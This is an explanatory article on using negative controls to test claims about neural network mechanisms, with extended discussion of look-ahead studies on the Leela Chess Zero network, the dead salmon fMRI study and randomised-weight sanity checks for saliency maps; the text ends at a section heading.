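# Negative controls for claims about a neural network's mechanisms when no mechanism-free baseline is certain

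## What is a negative control for a claim about a network's mechanism?

A negative control is a comparison case in which a test should find nothing. A biologist testing whether a compound kills bacteria also prepares a dish without the compound. If the bacteria die there too, something else is killing them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks work inside, need the same safeguard, because a positive result on one network means little if the test also comes out positive where the process it looks for is missing. Such a case is hard to find, since it is much harder to leave an algorithm out of a neural network and be sure that it is gone than to leave a compound out of a dish.

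### Networks, mechanisms and a chess example

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. It computes an output from each input layer by layer, and the intermediate results are called activations. The activations change from one input to the next, while the weights stay fixed. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them in many small steps to bring the outputs closer to the desired ones. Developers often save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. Nobody writes the procedure that the finished network follows. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

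A mechanism is the internal computation by which a network produces a behaviour. The word comes from causal modelling, where a mechanism is a function that turns some variables (the causes) into others (the effects), as *Mechanistic?* (2024) explains. A mechanistic claim is a claim that a particular network contains or uses a particular mechanism. The target network is the trained network that the claim is about.

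The chess engine Leela Chess Zero, for example, pairs a neural network with a search program that works through possible continuations. Without the search program, the network takes one position and outputs a probability for every legal move in a single pass. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) argued in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that the network looks ahead within that pass in some positions. Cruz (2025) extended the claim in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* to positions up to seven moves ahead.

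In one of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues used, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then mates with a rook on h4. "Move" here means one player's turn, so the rook move comes two moves after the knight move. The claim that the network looks two moves ahead means that, while it computes the knight move, it also computes something about the rook move and uses the result. Alternatively, the network may have learned many rules of thumb about the current board, such as that a knight attacking two pieces at once is usually well placed, and these may be enough to pick the knight move. A rival explanation is anything other than the claimed mechanism that would also produce a positive test result, and the purpose of negative controls is to expose such explanations.

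### Four strengths of claim

"The network looks two moves ahead" can mean at least four things, and each needs more evidence than the one before:

1. Information about the later move is present in the activations.
2. Training put the information there.
3. The network uses the information to arrive at its output.
4. The network computes its output by look-ahead and by no other algorithm.

The best continuation follows from the position on the board, which is the network's input. In a loose sense, then, any network that has not discarded its input contains information about the best continuation, whether or not it has been trained. Showing that this information has become easy to read off is more useful, but it does not establish that training was responsible. An untrained network also transforms its input, and some of those transformations may happen to make the information easier to read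 off. A claim about learning therefore needs a comparison with an untrained network.

It is well documented that a network's activations can contain information the network doesn't use. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image network that counts simple shapes. In its final layers, a simple probe could recover the total count from the activations at each object's location with more than 90 percent accuracy, yet replacing those activations left the network's answer unchanged. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly, but replacing an object's activations changed the answer. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that when a language model answered incorrectly, the correct answer was still recoverable from its final layer with 73.9 percent accuracy, 37 times the chance rate.

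Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, draws finer distinctions: "present ≠ attributed ≠ perturbable ≠ causally used". A researcher may trace an effect to a few components, or shift the output by altering them, and still not know whether the variable of interest was involved, because altering any important component shifts the output.

The claim about the algorithm is the hardest to support, because evidence that the network uses some information doesn't show how the network computed it or what it does with it afterwards. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes cases where several distinct features each appear to drive the same behaviour, with no principled way to identify the true cause. According to *Mechanistic?*, some researchers call an explanation mechanistic only if it covers the whole causal path from input to output.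 For the chess network, supporting "and by no other algorithm" would also require ruling out the possibility that rules of thumb choose the move and look-ahead only slightly changes its probability.

### The tests

A **probe** is a small model trained to read a quantity from a network's activations. For the chess claim, a researcher records activations on thousands of positions, labels each position with the best move two turns later, trains the probe to predict the label, and tests it on new positions. High accuracy supports a claim of presence, but less strongly if the probe is complex, because a complex probe can work out the answer from information that the network never combined. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reports this worry as a common reason for preferring linear probes, which only take weighted sums. Low accuracy is also ambiguous, because the probe may be too weak to read information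 that is present.

Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from a run on another input, to measure the activation's effect on the output. Suppose Huang and Chang's counting network outputs 2 for an image with two objects and 1 for the same image with one object removed. The researcher copies the activations at one location from the first run into the second and checks whether the output moves from 1 towards 2. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that copying from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying from the corrupted run into the intact one tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can identify different parts. If a neuron fires only when two earlier parts are both working, corrupting any of the three breaks the behaviour, but restoring the neuron alone repairs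 it.

Ablation removes or disables part of a network, often by setting its output to zero. If performance drops, the network was relying on that part. If performance holds, the part may have been idle, or other parts may have compensated for its loss. Morcos and Leavitt (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, cite a neuron that closely tracked a text's sentiment but could be removed with little effect on the network's ability to detect sentiment. They add that ablation shows what happens when a network loses something it had throughout training, but doesn't show whether the network needed to learn it in the first place.

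A **sparse autoencoder** is a model that rewrites activations as combinations of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then look at which inputs activate a direction, hoping that it stands for something a person can name, such as an exposed king. This produces a list of candidate parts that still need testing, and the list depends on the data given to the autoencoder. Lee and colleagues describe a direction for refusing requests that was found with chat-formatted text but did not carry over to ordinary web text.

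In an **interchange intervention**, the researcher writes a proposed algorithm as a set of variables, such as "best move two turns from now", and supplies an alignment map, a function that translates the network's activations into those variables. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, replaces an aligned variable's value in one run with its value from the other, and checks whether the output matches what the algorithm predicts for the same swap. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that match. Of the five tests, this one comes closest to testing the claim about the algorithm, but its validity depends on the alignment map, since a sufficiently flexible map might produce the match by itself.

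### Where the idea of a negative control comes from

In laboratory biology, a negative control is a case that the tested variable should leave unaffected, often because a crucial ingredient is absent, and a positive control is a treatment with a known effect. *The controls that got out of control*, an essay on control experiments, gives roughly these definitions. Hunter, Koenig and Bind (2025), in *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework*, describe an experiment that used both to look for compounds that stop bacteria from forming biofilm, a protective layer that can make them more resistant to antibiotics. The negative controls received no compound, so biofilm should grow in them. The positive controls received an antibiotic that blocks biofilm completely. If no biofilm grows in the negative controls, its absence from a treated sample is not evidence that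 the compound works. If biofilm grows in the positive controls, the experiment cannot detect a compound that works, so an apparent failure is not evidence that a compound is ineffective.

A negative control is a comparison case in which a test for the claimed mechanism should find nothing if it detects only that mechanism. A positive control is a case that researchers know has the mechanism, so the test should find it there.

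Epidemiologists adapted negative controls to observational data. In *Negative controls and how to use them*, Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) credit Lipsitch and colleagues (2010) with popularizing the term in epidemiology. Lipsitch and colleagues defined a negative control as a variable that has no causal link with the exposure or outcome it is meant to check, but is open to the same biases as the variable it stands in for.

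In a study of air pollution and deaths, today's pollution cannot have caused yesterday's deaths, but the season affects both days in much the same way. If today's pollution is still associated with yesterday's deaths after adjusting for yesterday's pollution, the analysis is biased. The same bias probably inflates the link between today's pollution and today's deaths.

Schuemie and colleagues later proposed a different scheme, which Bots and colleagues also describe. It uses many controls instead of requiring shared biases. The two original applications used 37 and 67 controls, and the spread of results across the controls showed how large an association the method tends to produce when no effect exists.

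A clean result on a control does not rule out bias. *Negative controls* (2023) notes that two opposing biases can cancel and leave a control looking null. It also notes that a control can pick up a bias that the main comparison does not share.

### The dead salmon

The best-known demonstration of what happens without a negative control comes from brain imaging. Functional magnetic resonance imaging divides the brain into tens of thousands of small volumes, called voxels, and the analysis tests each one for a change in signal during a task. Bennett, Baird and colleagues scanned a dead salmon, presented the scan on a 2009 poster, and published it in 2010 in *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*. During the scan, they showed the salmon 48 photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what emotion each person was feeling.

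The analysis marked a cluster of voxels in the salmon's brain cavity, and a smaller one in its spinal column, as active while the photographs were on display. With no brain activity, a voxel had a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the threshold, so about 130 of the 130,000 or so voxels in a typical scan would pass. When the team corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even at much more lenient settings. Every major software package already included the correction, yet between a quarter and two-fifths of studies in the five journals that Bennett and colleagues checked had not used it.

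Readers of those studies saw only living brains, where activity during a social task is plausible, so a false cluster looks like a finding. With the salmon, they knew the right answer was "nothing". The salmon study won an Ig Nobel prize, and a Scientific American blog post, *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*, credits it with changing how the field thinks about such corrections. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the lesson to neural networks.

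### Three places to put a control

To test a mechanistic claim, researchers run inputs through a network and analyse the result. A control can change the inputs, the network or the analysis.

With a control on the inputs, the researcher runs the unchanged target network on cases where the mechanism should be idle, such as chess positions with one obvious recapture. However, the researcher cannot be certain that look-ahead is idle in those positions. A wrong answer does not guarantee it either, because look-ahead could still run and something else could override its result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines whether this happens in the same chess network on puzzles it gets wrong.

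A control on the network keeps the inputs and the analysis the same but replaces the network with a random-weight network, an early checkpoint, a weaker player, or a network whose design rules out the mechanism.

A control on the analysis keeps the network and inputs the same but breaks the link between the procedure and the quantity in the claim. A researcher can train a probe on shuffled labels or, as Barez and colleagues recommend for ablation, remove random components of the same total size as the suspected ones. Saliency maps are heat maps meant to show which parts of an image drove a network's answer. Morcos and Leavitt recount that many of them looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that depends on neither the network nor its training data.

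Whether a claim passes a scrambled control can depend on how the control is built. Eftekharizadeh gave language models a hint that named a wrong answer, then looked for a direction in the activations that carried the hint while a model explained its choice. In the strongest case, intervening on that direction had a clear effect, larger than the effect of a random direction with similar geometry. The result would have passed if that had been the only control, but a direction fitted by the same procedure to shuffled hint labels reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect.

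Controls that change different parts of an experiment test different rival explanations. If a probe scores well on shuffled labels, it can fit almost any labels. A low score on shuffled labels rules out that explanation for its high score on the true labels, but the probe might still score just as high on the true labels with an untrained network.

### What makes a mechanistic claim falsifiable

A mechanistic claim is falsifiable when its author names a control and a result on that control that would count against the claim. Morcos and Leavitt regard the shortage of such claims as the main obstacle to reliable interpretability research. They especially criticize the habit of testing a hypothesis without saying what a null outcome would look like. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) includes falsifiability in its definition of a valid explanation in the field.

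Morcos and Leavitt give an example about feature-selective neurons, which respond to one kind of thing, such as curves. They start with the hypothesis that such neurons are the foundation of how networks function. No result could refute it, because nobody can say what it would mean for it to be false. A better version predicts that selective neurons exist, but it gives no baseline for how many to expect by chance, and such neurons could exist without mattering. A still better version predicts that removing them lowers accuracy. Their strong version predicts that removing curve-selective neurons lowers accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective the neurons are. It also includes the competing hypothesis that the network relies more on patterns spread across many neurons, in which case removing those patterns should lower accuracy more.

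In the chess example, the claim that "the network looks ahead" excludes very little. The claim that "a probe can read the move two turns ahead" excludes more, but it leaves open the possibility that the probe computes the move itself. A researcher might instead decide in advance that the probe must score at least 20 percentage points higher on the trained network than on an untrained copy. If it doesn't, this test gives no support to the claim that training put the information there. The figure of 20 is only an illustration, but setting some figure beforehand matters because, as *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues, a claim that misses a threshold set before the analysis cannot be quietly replaced by a weaker one afterwards. Bots and colleagues similarly ask epidemiologists to state in writing what will count as a null result.

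A failed control usually weakens the evidence for a mechanism without showing that the mechanism is absent. If the probe scores as well on the untrained copy, the trained network may still look ahead, but in a form that this probe cannot distinguish from what was there before training. Eftekharizadeh therefore treats the tested pathway as "not established" when a control fails. Similarly, in a brain stimulation experiment described by Hunter and colleagues, some participants who received no stimulation still showed a significant change in response accuracy, so the researchers had to treat changes in the stimulated groups with caution. To conclude that a network lacks a mechanism, a researcher also needs a positive control to show that the test would have found the mechanism if it were there.

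### Assurance of absence and match

A negative control's usefulness depends on its assurance of absence and its match. Assurance of absence is how strong the grounds are for believing that the control lacks the mechanism. Match is how closely the control resembles the target in everything else. These two standards correspond closely to the two conditions of Lipsitch and colleagues.

The evidence that a negative control lacks the mechanism can be strong or weak. For epidemiologists who need a drug that does not cause a certain illness, Bots and colleagues recommend looking for a product label that does not list the illness, large studies that found no association, and a lack of convincing case reports. For a network, the evidence might be a limit built into its design, an argument that random weights are very unlikely to implement look-ahead, or only the observation that the network plays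 badly. We can be fairly sure that an untrained copy of the chess network lacks look-ahead, because its weights have not been trained on chess at all.

The untrained copy is a poor match. It has the same layers and receives the same positions, but it lacks everything that training produced, including any ability to tell which pieces are valuable or which squares are under attack. If a test comes out positive on the trained network and negative on the copy, the difference could be due to look-ahead or to any of these other things. A checkpoint saved shortly before the end of training is an excellent match, because it plays almost as well as the finished network and has similar activations. But it very probably also looks ahead if the finished network does.

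The two standards tend to conflict because a mechanism that matters has effects throughout the network. If look-ahead helps the chess network win, removing it weakens the network and changes many of its activations, so the control no longer resembles the target. Choosing a control that plays equally well restores the resemblance, but its equal strength is a reason to suspect that it uses look-ahead too. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) describes the general problem that when the features a test relies on are effects of the thing being tested, it is hard to remove that thing and keep the features, so researchers may have to compare several imperfect controls instead.

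Assurance that the effect is absent does not always conflict with a close match. In the pollution example, one day's pollution cannot cause the previous day's deaths, and the two days are still very similar. The dead salmon certainly had no brain activity but was a rather poor match for a living subject. It still shared the one feature that mattered for its purpose, a noisy signal tested in thousands of places at once. It could not have exposed an error that depends on blood flowing through a living brain.

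A control is contaminated if it has the mechanism it was meant to lack. Microbiologists face a similar problem with blank samples, which should contain no bacteria. *Considerations and best practices in animal science 16S ribosomal RNA gene sequencing* warns that extraction kits carry microbial DNA, which in extreme cases makes up everything the sequencing machine detects. A microbiologist can often identify the stray species and trace them to the kit. It is harder for an interpretability researcher to explain a positive result on a control network, because the result looks the same whether the test is indiscriminate or the control contains the mechanism.

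## Why are inputs without the mechanism hard to find?

A control on the inputs is the simplest kind, because it needs no second network. For the chess claim, it would be a set of positions in which Leela's network picks its move without looking ahead. Jenner and colleagues had no such set, and their experiments illustrate why one is hard to make.

### The experiments on Leela

Leela's network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights. It keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. Its attention heads copy information between squares, and each head has a 64-by-64 grid of numbers that set how much each square receives from every other. At the end, the network scores a move using only the activations on the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might store future moves in the same way, on the squares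 those moves involve.

The rook's move to h4 is the third move of the knight puzzle, counting Black's capture. If the network looks ahead, the activations on h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move, even though no piece moves to h4 this turn.

They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess, each with a single winning move and a recorded best line of play. To remove puzzles that rules of thumb can solve, they discarded those where a much weaker network, with 390,000 weights, gave more than 10 percent probability to any move the solver has to find. They also required Leela to give each of those moves at least 50 percent, and the weaker network to give the opponent's reply at least 50 percent, so that there was one definite future move to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5 percent.

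Activation patching needs a second, corrupted board for each puzzle. A program generated a few hundred small changes per position, such as adding a pawn, removing one, or moving another piece to an empty square. It kept a change only if Leela's probability for the winning move fell below 10 percent while the weaker network's output barely changed. Of these, it chose the one that altered the weaker network's move probabilities least. Jenner and colleagues reasoned that such a change should affect look-ahead but have little effect on shallow rules.

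They measured effects in log odds, the natural logarithm of a move's probability divided by the probability that it is not chosen. Replacing the activations on the third-move square in layer 10 lowered the winning move's log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50 percent to 13 percent. For comparison, they took the largest drop from any other square in each puzzle, excluding the first-move square and the altered square, which matter for reasons unrelated to look-ahead. These drops averaged 0.55, even though each was the largest of 61.

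The twelfth head in layer 12 often carries information from the third-move square to the first-move square. Setting that single entry of its grid to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the other 4,095 entries to zero together. Other heads follow the legal moves of one kind of piece, such as rooks. In puzzles with longer lines, Jenner and colleagues blocked the information leaving the third-move square through the heads for the piece that will land there, and the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces did little, and so did blocking a random square.

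A probe on the chess network Leela identified, with 92 percent accuracy, the square where the third move lands. The same kind of probe reached 15 percent on a randomly initialised copy of Leela, so the probe was not simply working out the move by itself. In *38.3*, a podcast interview by Filan (2024), Jenner called the result very suggestive, but would have been "pretty worried" about any mechanistic claim that rested on the probe alone.

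Apart from the random copy, these comparisons are between different parts of one network on one set of puzzles. They are good evidence that the third-move square and one route out of it are special, but they don't show whether the same tests would also come out positive on positions where the network does not look ahead.

### Later studies of the same claim

Cruz applied the same methods to longer lines and sorted the puzzles by where the pieces land. In a "112" puzzle, the opponent captures on the square where the first move landed, and the third move lands somewhere else. In a "123" puzzle, all three squares differ. The fifth-move square mattered in most types of five-move puzzle. A probe could recover the seventh move's square somewhat better than from a random network, though its accuracy was low. The head in layer 12 that Jenner and colleagues had singled out also mattered for the fifth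 and seventh moves.

The results depended heavily on the type of puzzle. That head had its strongest effect in puzzles of type 112, while no attention head had a strong effect in types 122 and 123. Patching the fifth-move square had a large effect in five-move puzzles of type 11223 and almost none in those of type 11233.

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek reran the original tests on 23,601 puzzles that Leela solves, and their probe reached 90 percent. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied a newer Leela network. They replaced its layers with approximations built from sparse, more readable features, and traced which features influence a move. They report that in one example position they recovered the look-ahead finding and found a more complete chain of computation behind it. This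 evidence covers only one position, but it comes from a different network and doesn't rely on a probe.

The positive finding has held up fairly well, but none of these studies provides a set of positions where the network is known not to look ahead.

### Why nobody can certify an idle position

Jenner and colleagues write that they are "not claiming that Leela uses look-ahead in every state". In a blog post about the work, they add that, anecdotally, the mechanisms they found are much less common in random positions. So look-ahead probably plays no part in many positions, but it is hard to be sure of this for any particular one.

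Unlike an ordinary chess program, Leela's network has no search routine that a programmer can switch off. It carries out the same sequence of operations on every position, and every attention head computes something each time. To establish that the network isn't using look-ahead on a given position, a researcher would need a reliable test for look-ahead, but the researcher wanted such positions in order to find out whether the test is reliable.

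Positions where the tests find no effect cannot serve as negative controls for the same tests, because choosing controls by their negative results guarantees that they will pass. For example, Jenner told Filan that some puzzles show basically no effect even after all the filtering. The team inspected some of them and could often explain the missing effect, though Jenner granted that this perhaps shouldn't convince readers.

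A missing effect can also mean that another part of the network compensated. Sandmann and colleagues found such a backup for the head in layer 12. In one group of puzzles, cutting that head's route from the third-move square to the first-move square stopped the network from ranking the correct move first in 29.9 percent of cases. Cutting the matching route in a layer 13 head as well raised this to 44.4 percent. A researcher who tested only the layer 12 head would have missed look-ahead in some of these puzzles.

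The remaining option is to choose positions without using the tests. Possible choices are easy positions, positions the network gets wrong, corrupted positions, and positions that superficially resemble the puzzles.

### Easy positions

Leela's network may look ahead even when the best move is obvious and look-ahead is unnecessary. People skip calculation in such positions because it takes effort, but the network uses the same amount of computation for every position, so it saves nothing by leaving look-ahead out.

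The puzzles that the weaker network solves are natural candidates for an easy set. But the fact that a network with few resources can solve them doesn't establish that Leela solves them in the same way. The project's early experiments give some evidence on this. Before Jenner and colleagues introduced the filter, they used ordinary tactics puzzles and got promising results that were noisy and often small. After the filter, effects that they had seen on some fraction of the inputs appeared more reliably. This fits their view that pattern matching is enough for many ordinary puzzles. It also means that the unfiltered set mixed positions that had the effect with others, in unknown proportion.

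Even a position with a checkmate in one move can involve more than the current move. Lin and colleagues describe one in which White can mate at once by capturing a pawn with the queen. The newer Leela network gave that move a probability of only 28.8 percent, compared with 35.8 percent for a pawn capture. When they removed a white pawn that seemed unrelated to the mate, the queen move rose to 91.7 percent. They traced its low probability in the original position to features concerned with defence. One of these responds to squares where an enemy rook or queen could threaten check within two moves, and shifting its activation to another square changed the probability of the pawn capture by about three percentage points. The effect is small, and the feature may be a learned pattern rather than look-ahead. Even so, this position would be a poor choice for a control set of positions that need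 no look-ahead.

Easy positions are also a poor match for the filtered puzzles. The filter favoured sacrifices, in which a player gives up a piece for a later gain. The first and second moves landed on the same square in 83 percent of the filtered puzzles, compared with 47 percent of the original ones. If the tests gave weaker results on easy positions, the cause could be less look-ahead or fewer sacrifices.

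### Positions the network gets wrong

A wrong answer may not mean that look-ahead was missing, even when a short forced mate was available, because the network may have found the correct move in an earlier layer. Sandmann and colleagues examined such failures by adapting the logit lens, a technique that applies a network's output stage to the activations of an earlier layer and gives the move the network would choose if it stopped there. In many puzzles that Leela fails, a middle layer ranks the correct move first, but later layers rank another move above it. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles.

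Look-ahead was still measurable in these failures. A probe identified the third move's landing square with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent on solved puzzles. Part of that gap may come from the puzzles themselves, because probes on a random network also did worse on the failed puzzles than on the solved ones. Setting the single attention entry in layer 12 to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the failed puzzles, as it had in the solved ones.

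Sandmann and colleagues also counted the individual puzzles that showed look-ahead, meaning that patching the third-move square hurt the correct move more than 95 percent of patches to random squares did. Of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles they could use for patching, 85.9 percent met that standard. Random squares are a lenient comparison, since the third-move square is usually where the pieces are fighting and most random squares are not. Jenner and colleagues used a stricter comparison, the most damaging other square. Still, the result is far above the 5 percent that random squares would give, and it agrees with the results for the probe and the attention entry.

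The failures seem to come from a learned preference for safe play, which Sandmann and colleagues say overrides a solution that the network has already found. In 68.3 percent of the forgotten puzzles, Leela replaced the winning move with a quiet one. When they shifted the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles.

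Sandmann and colleagues selected these puzzles because Leela had already found the solution at a middle layer. They also required Leela to find the follow-up moves once the first move was on the board. The forgotten puzzles therefore show that Leela can fail even when look-ahead is active, but they can't be used to estimate how often look-ahead is active when Leela fails.

Puzzles that no layer ever solves might make a cleaner set, but there are two reasons for doubt. First, the same shift away from caution also solved 34.4 percent of them. The network may have partly computed the solutions, or bold moves may just tend to be right in puzzles, which would require no look-ahead. Second, Jenner and colleagues explain that they discarded failures because Leela may be representing one of many possible wrong continuations when it fails a puzzle. A probe for the correct third move would then find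 nothing even though the network was looking ahead along another line.

### Corrupted positions

The corrupted boards in the patching experiments match the originals well because they differ by only one piece or pawn. However, they are not a set of positions without look-ahead, and the method doesn't require them to be.

Suppose we add a black knight on g2 to the knight puzzle. It guards h4, so Black can now capture the rook there, and White's knight move to g6 no longer works. A network that looks ahead should lower the probability of that move because it has computed something about the rook's arrival on h4 and Black's reply. Look-ahead would then have run on both boards and produced different results. The selection rule makes such cases more likely because it keeps changes that affect Leela's choice but barely affect the weaker network's.

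Patching between the two boards locates the information that differs between them, but it does not show whether the mechanism was active on one board and idle on the other. If look-ahead computed the same thing on both, patching the part of the network that performs it would have no effect, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that that part was not involved.

In Cruz's 609 puzzles with more than one good line, corrupting the squares that matter for one line often led Leela to choose the other. The network apparently had another continuation to fall back on, so the mechanism was probably far from idle on those corrupted boards. Jenner described a similar but informal observation to Filan. In a few puzzles with two ways to start a mating attack, interfering with one of them left Leela's assessment of the position high, while interfering with both lowered it by more than the two separate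 effects combined.

A more drastic corruption, such as scattering the pieces at random, would probably disrupt any sensible plan. But it would also change almost every activation, so the inputs would no longer be matched, and a difference in the results could have almost any cause.

### Positions matched on surface features

The last option is to look for natural positions that resemble the puzzles, perhaps with the same pieces, king position and tempting first move, but contain no combination. This would deal with the problem of the sacrifices, because the control set could include as many tempting sacrifices as the puzzles do.

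The more closely a control position resembles the real puzzle, though, the more reason there is to look ahead. For example, the knight might still be able to go to g6, but a black bishop on d2 could drop back to h6 and block the rook's check. The knight move looks just as attractive as in the real puzzle, and to reject it, a network has to take the rook's check and the bishop's reply into account in some form. A good player would calculate longer here than in a quiet position, and Leela may also look ahead more.

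Loosening the match doesn't solve the problem, because it is unclear which features a researcher can safely let vary. The results from Cruz show that even a feature as simple as the pattern of landing squares can matter a lot. Although patching individual heads has little effect in the 123 puzzles, they may be poor controls for the 112 puzzles, because the network may look ahead in both groups but do it differently. When Jenner and colleagues split their own puzzles by whether the first two moves land on the same square, most of the effects were weaker but similar in kind where the squares differed. The exception was the head in layer 12. When the squares differed, clearing the 4,095 other entries did more damage than clearing the one from the third-move square.

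People can also disagree about whether "the rook can reach h4 and nothing guards it" is a surface feature of the position or the beginning of look-ahead. The main criticism of the Leela results depends on the answer.

### Look-ahead or learned patterns?

Commenting on Jenner and colleagues' blog post, one reader proposed that Leela has learned to recognise multi-move patterns. Such a network might first learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. With more training, it would learn the exceptions, such as a black knight on g2 or a black bishop on d2. It would then have stored a detailed description of the positions in which this attack succeeds, without ever working through the moves.

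This rival explanation fits the experiments well. The stored pattern requires h4 to be available to the rook, so corrupting the activations on h4 would harm the network's choice. Information about h4 would also have to reach g6, where the network scores the knight move. The reader argued that the paper's methods cannot separate the two explanations even in principle, because both require the same information and differ only in how the network arrived at it.

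Chess networks can store tactical patterns by square. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that a related network, Maia-3, has features for forks and pins that are strongest on the squares involved. But a network that looks ahead would probably have such features too.

Jenner replied that the two explanations are ends of a continuum. A network could learn the attack for one exact arrangement of pieces, then for its mirror image, then for any rook mate on the h-file, and so on up to a very general procedure. Jenner placed Leela somewhere in the middle and pointed to the attention head as evidence of a mechanism that many different positions share. Cruz's work gives some support to both sides. The same head serves the third, fifth and seventh moves, which suggests a reusable procedure, but the large differences between puzzle types suggest a collection of specialised ones.

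The reader later tested the pattern explanation on chess problems composed by people, where stored patterns should help less because the positions are unusual. After checking the solutions with a conventional engine, the reader kept 1,895 problems with exactly one winning move. Leela found the first move in slightly more than half. The reader then looked at the network's second output, which estimates the chances of a win, draw or loss. If Leela finds the first move by computing the mate, it should also predict a win. Its average win probability was around 40 percent on the problems it solved, however long the mate was, and about 30 percent on those it failed. Longer mates were not harder for it either. The reader concluded that calculation cannot account for a substantial part of the network's strength, but conceded that a mixture of patterns and occasional look-ahead would also fit the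 results.

Jenner answered that the problems may be so hard that Leela often gets the first move right by luck, because the move looks natural, without working out why it wins. The weaker-network filter was meant to exclude such cases. Jenner also predicted that, on the composed problems, the weaker network would give the first move a fair probability, Leela would be less confident, and the patching effects would be smaller. Anyone with both networks could check these predictions. The reader had also considered such a filter, but worried that it would select positions that are hard for this type of network in general. Their views were closer than the exchange suggests, since Jenner thought it quite plausible that look-ahead contributes only a small part of Leela's strength.

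Later figures from Sandmann and colleagues make the win-probability test less convincing. Leela's average win probability was 63.0 percent on solved puzzles and 21.6 percent on forgotten ones, but the look-ahead tests were positive on both. The win estimate was close to an average over the moves the network was likely to play. If the network ranked the correct first move highest but gave it only a modest probability, its win estimate would also be modest whether or not it had looked ahead, so a low estimate cannot show that look-ahead is absent.

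### A control that would separate the two explanations

Testing more positions of the kinds above won't settle the question, because Leela's training has probably covered every common tactical pattern. A useful control has to remove the pattern while still allowing look-ahead to work. The reader proposed a thought experiment that does this. Suppose we train a network both to choose moves and to predict whether a position contains a forced mate, but we remove all examples of one tactical motif from the mate-prediction data and keep them in the move-choice data. A network that looks ahead could follow its own move choices to the final position and recognise the mate there. A network that relies on stored patterns should miss the mate, because it has never learned to connect this motif with one.

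Jenner expected the mate prediction to succeed for a narrow motif whether or not the network looks ahead, because the two outputs share most of their computation. If so, success would be weak evidence for look-ahead. One remedy is to withhold the motif from both kinds of training data and repeat the experiment with increasingly broad motifs, from one arrangement of pieces to all mates along the back rank. Each network would need to be compared with another trained on the same amount of data with the motif included.

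If the network trained without the motif fails on it while the twin succeeds, even on narrow motifs, that is strong evidence against a general look-ahead procedure. If it succeeds on broad motifs, and the third-move square and the route out of it matter there as they do elsewhere, stored patterns become a much less plausible explanation. The researcher would have strong grounds for believing that the pattern is absent, because they chose the training data, and the twins would match closely in everything else. This test requires a series of new training runs, since nobody can remove a motif from the data that Leela has already learned from.

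## What does a comparison with randomly initialised networks show?

When a researcher can't be sure that any input leaves a mechanism inactive, they can keep the inputs and replace the network. The easiest replacement to make is a copy of the target network with random weights. This copy almost certainly lacks the mechanism, but it is a poor match for the target network in other ways.

The researcher keeps the architecture, randomises the weights, repeats the whole analysis on the random network, and compares the results. This includes fitting a new probe, because a probe fitted to the trained network would fail on the random one just because the two networks arrange their activations differently. Likewise, a researcher who reports the best result from all 15 layers of the chess network has to search all 15 layers of the random copy too, because otherwise the trained network has more chances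 to score well.

### The tests on saliency maps

The comparison became well known through work on heat maps called saliency maps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues applied it to several popular methods for making these maps.

The simplest method computes a gradient, which measures how much the network's answer would change if each pixel changed slightly. The gradient depends on the weights. For a network that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from two pixels, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so new weights give a new map. More elaborate methods process the gradient further to make the map look cleaner, and this processing can remove the dependence on the weights.

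Adebayo and colleagues randomised the layers of a trained image classifier one after another, starting from the output, until no trained weights remained. The plain gradient map changed, as did the map from GradCAM, which uses the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero as it traces the gradient back to the image, gave almost the same map throughout. Such a map cannot help find faults in what the network has learned, because it looks almost the same when all the weights are random.

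Maps from two other methods seemed to hardly depend on the weights when compared by eye, but to depend on them strongly when compared by signed values. The outline of a junco, a small bird, was still visible in the maps for its photograph after many layers had random weights, probably because both methods multiply the gradient by the image itself. But the signs of the values, which distinguish evidence for an answer from evidence against it, became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were random.

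Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95 percent of the false labels but did no better than guessing on new images. If a method gives the same map for such a network as for one trained on the correct labels, the map does not explain how images relate to their labels. Some methods failed this test too.

The tests can show that a method is unsuitable, but a method that passes them may still produce incorrect maps. For example, a program that converted the weights into meaningless speckles would pass the first test, because new weights would give new speckles.

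### Several kinds of random network

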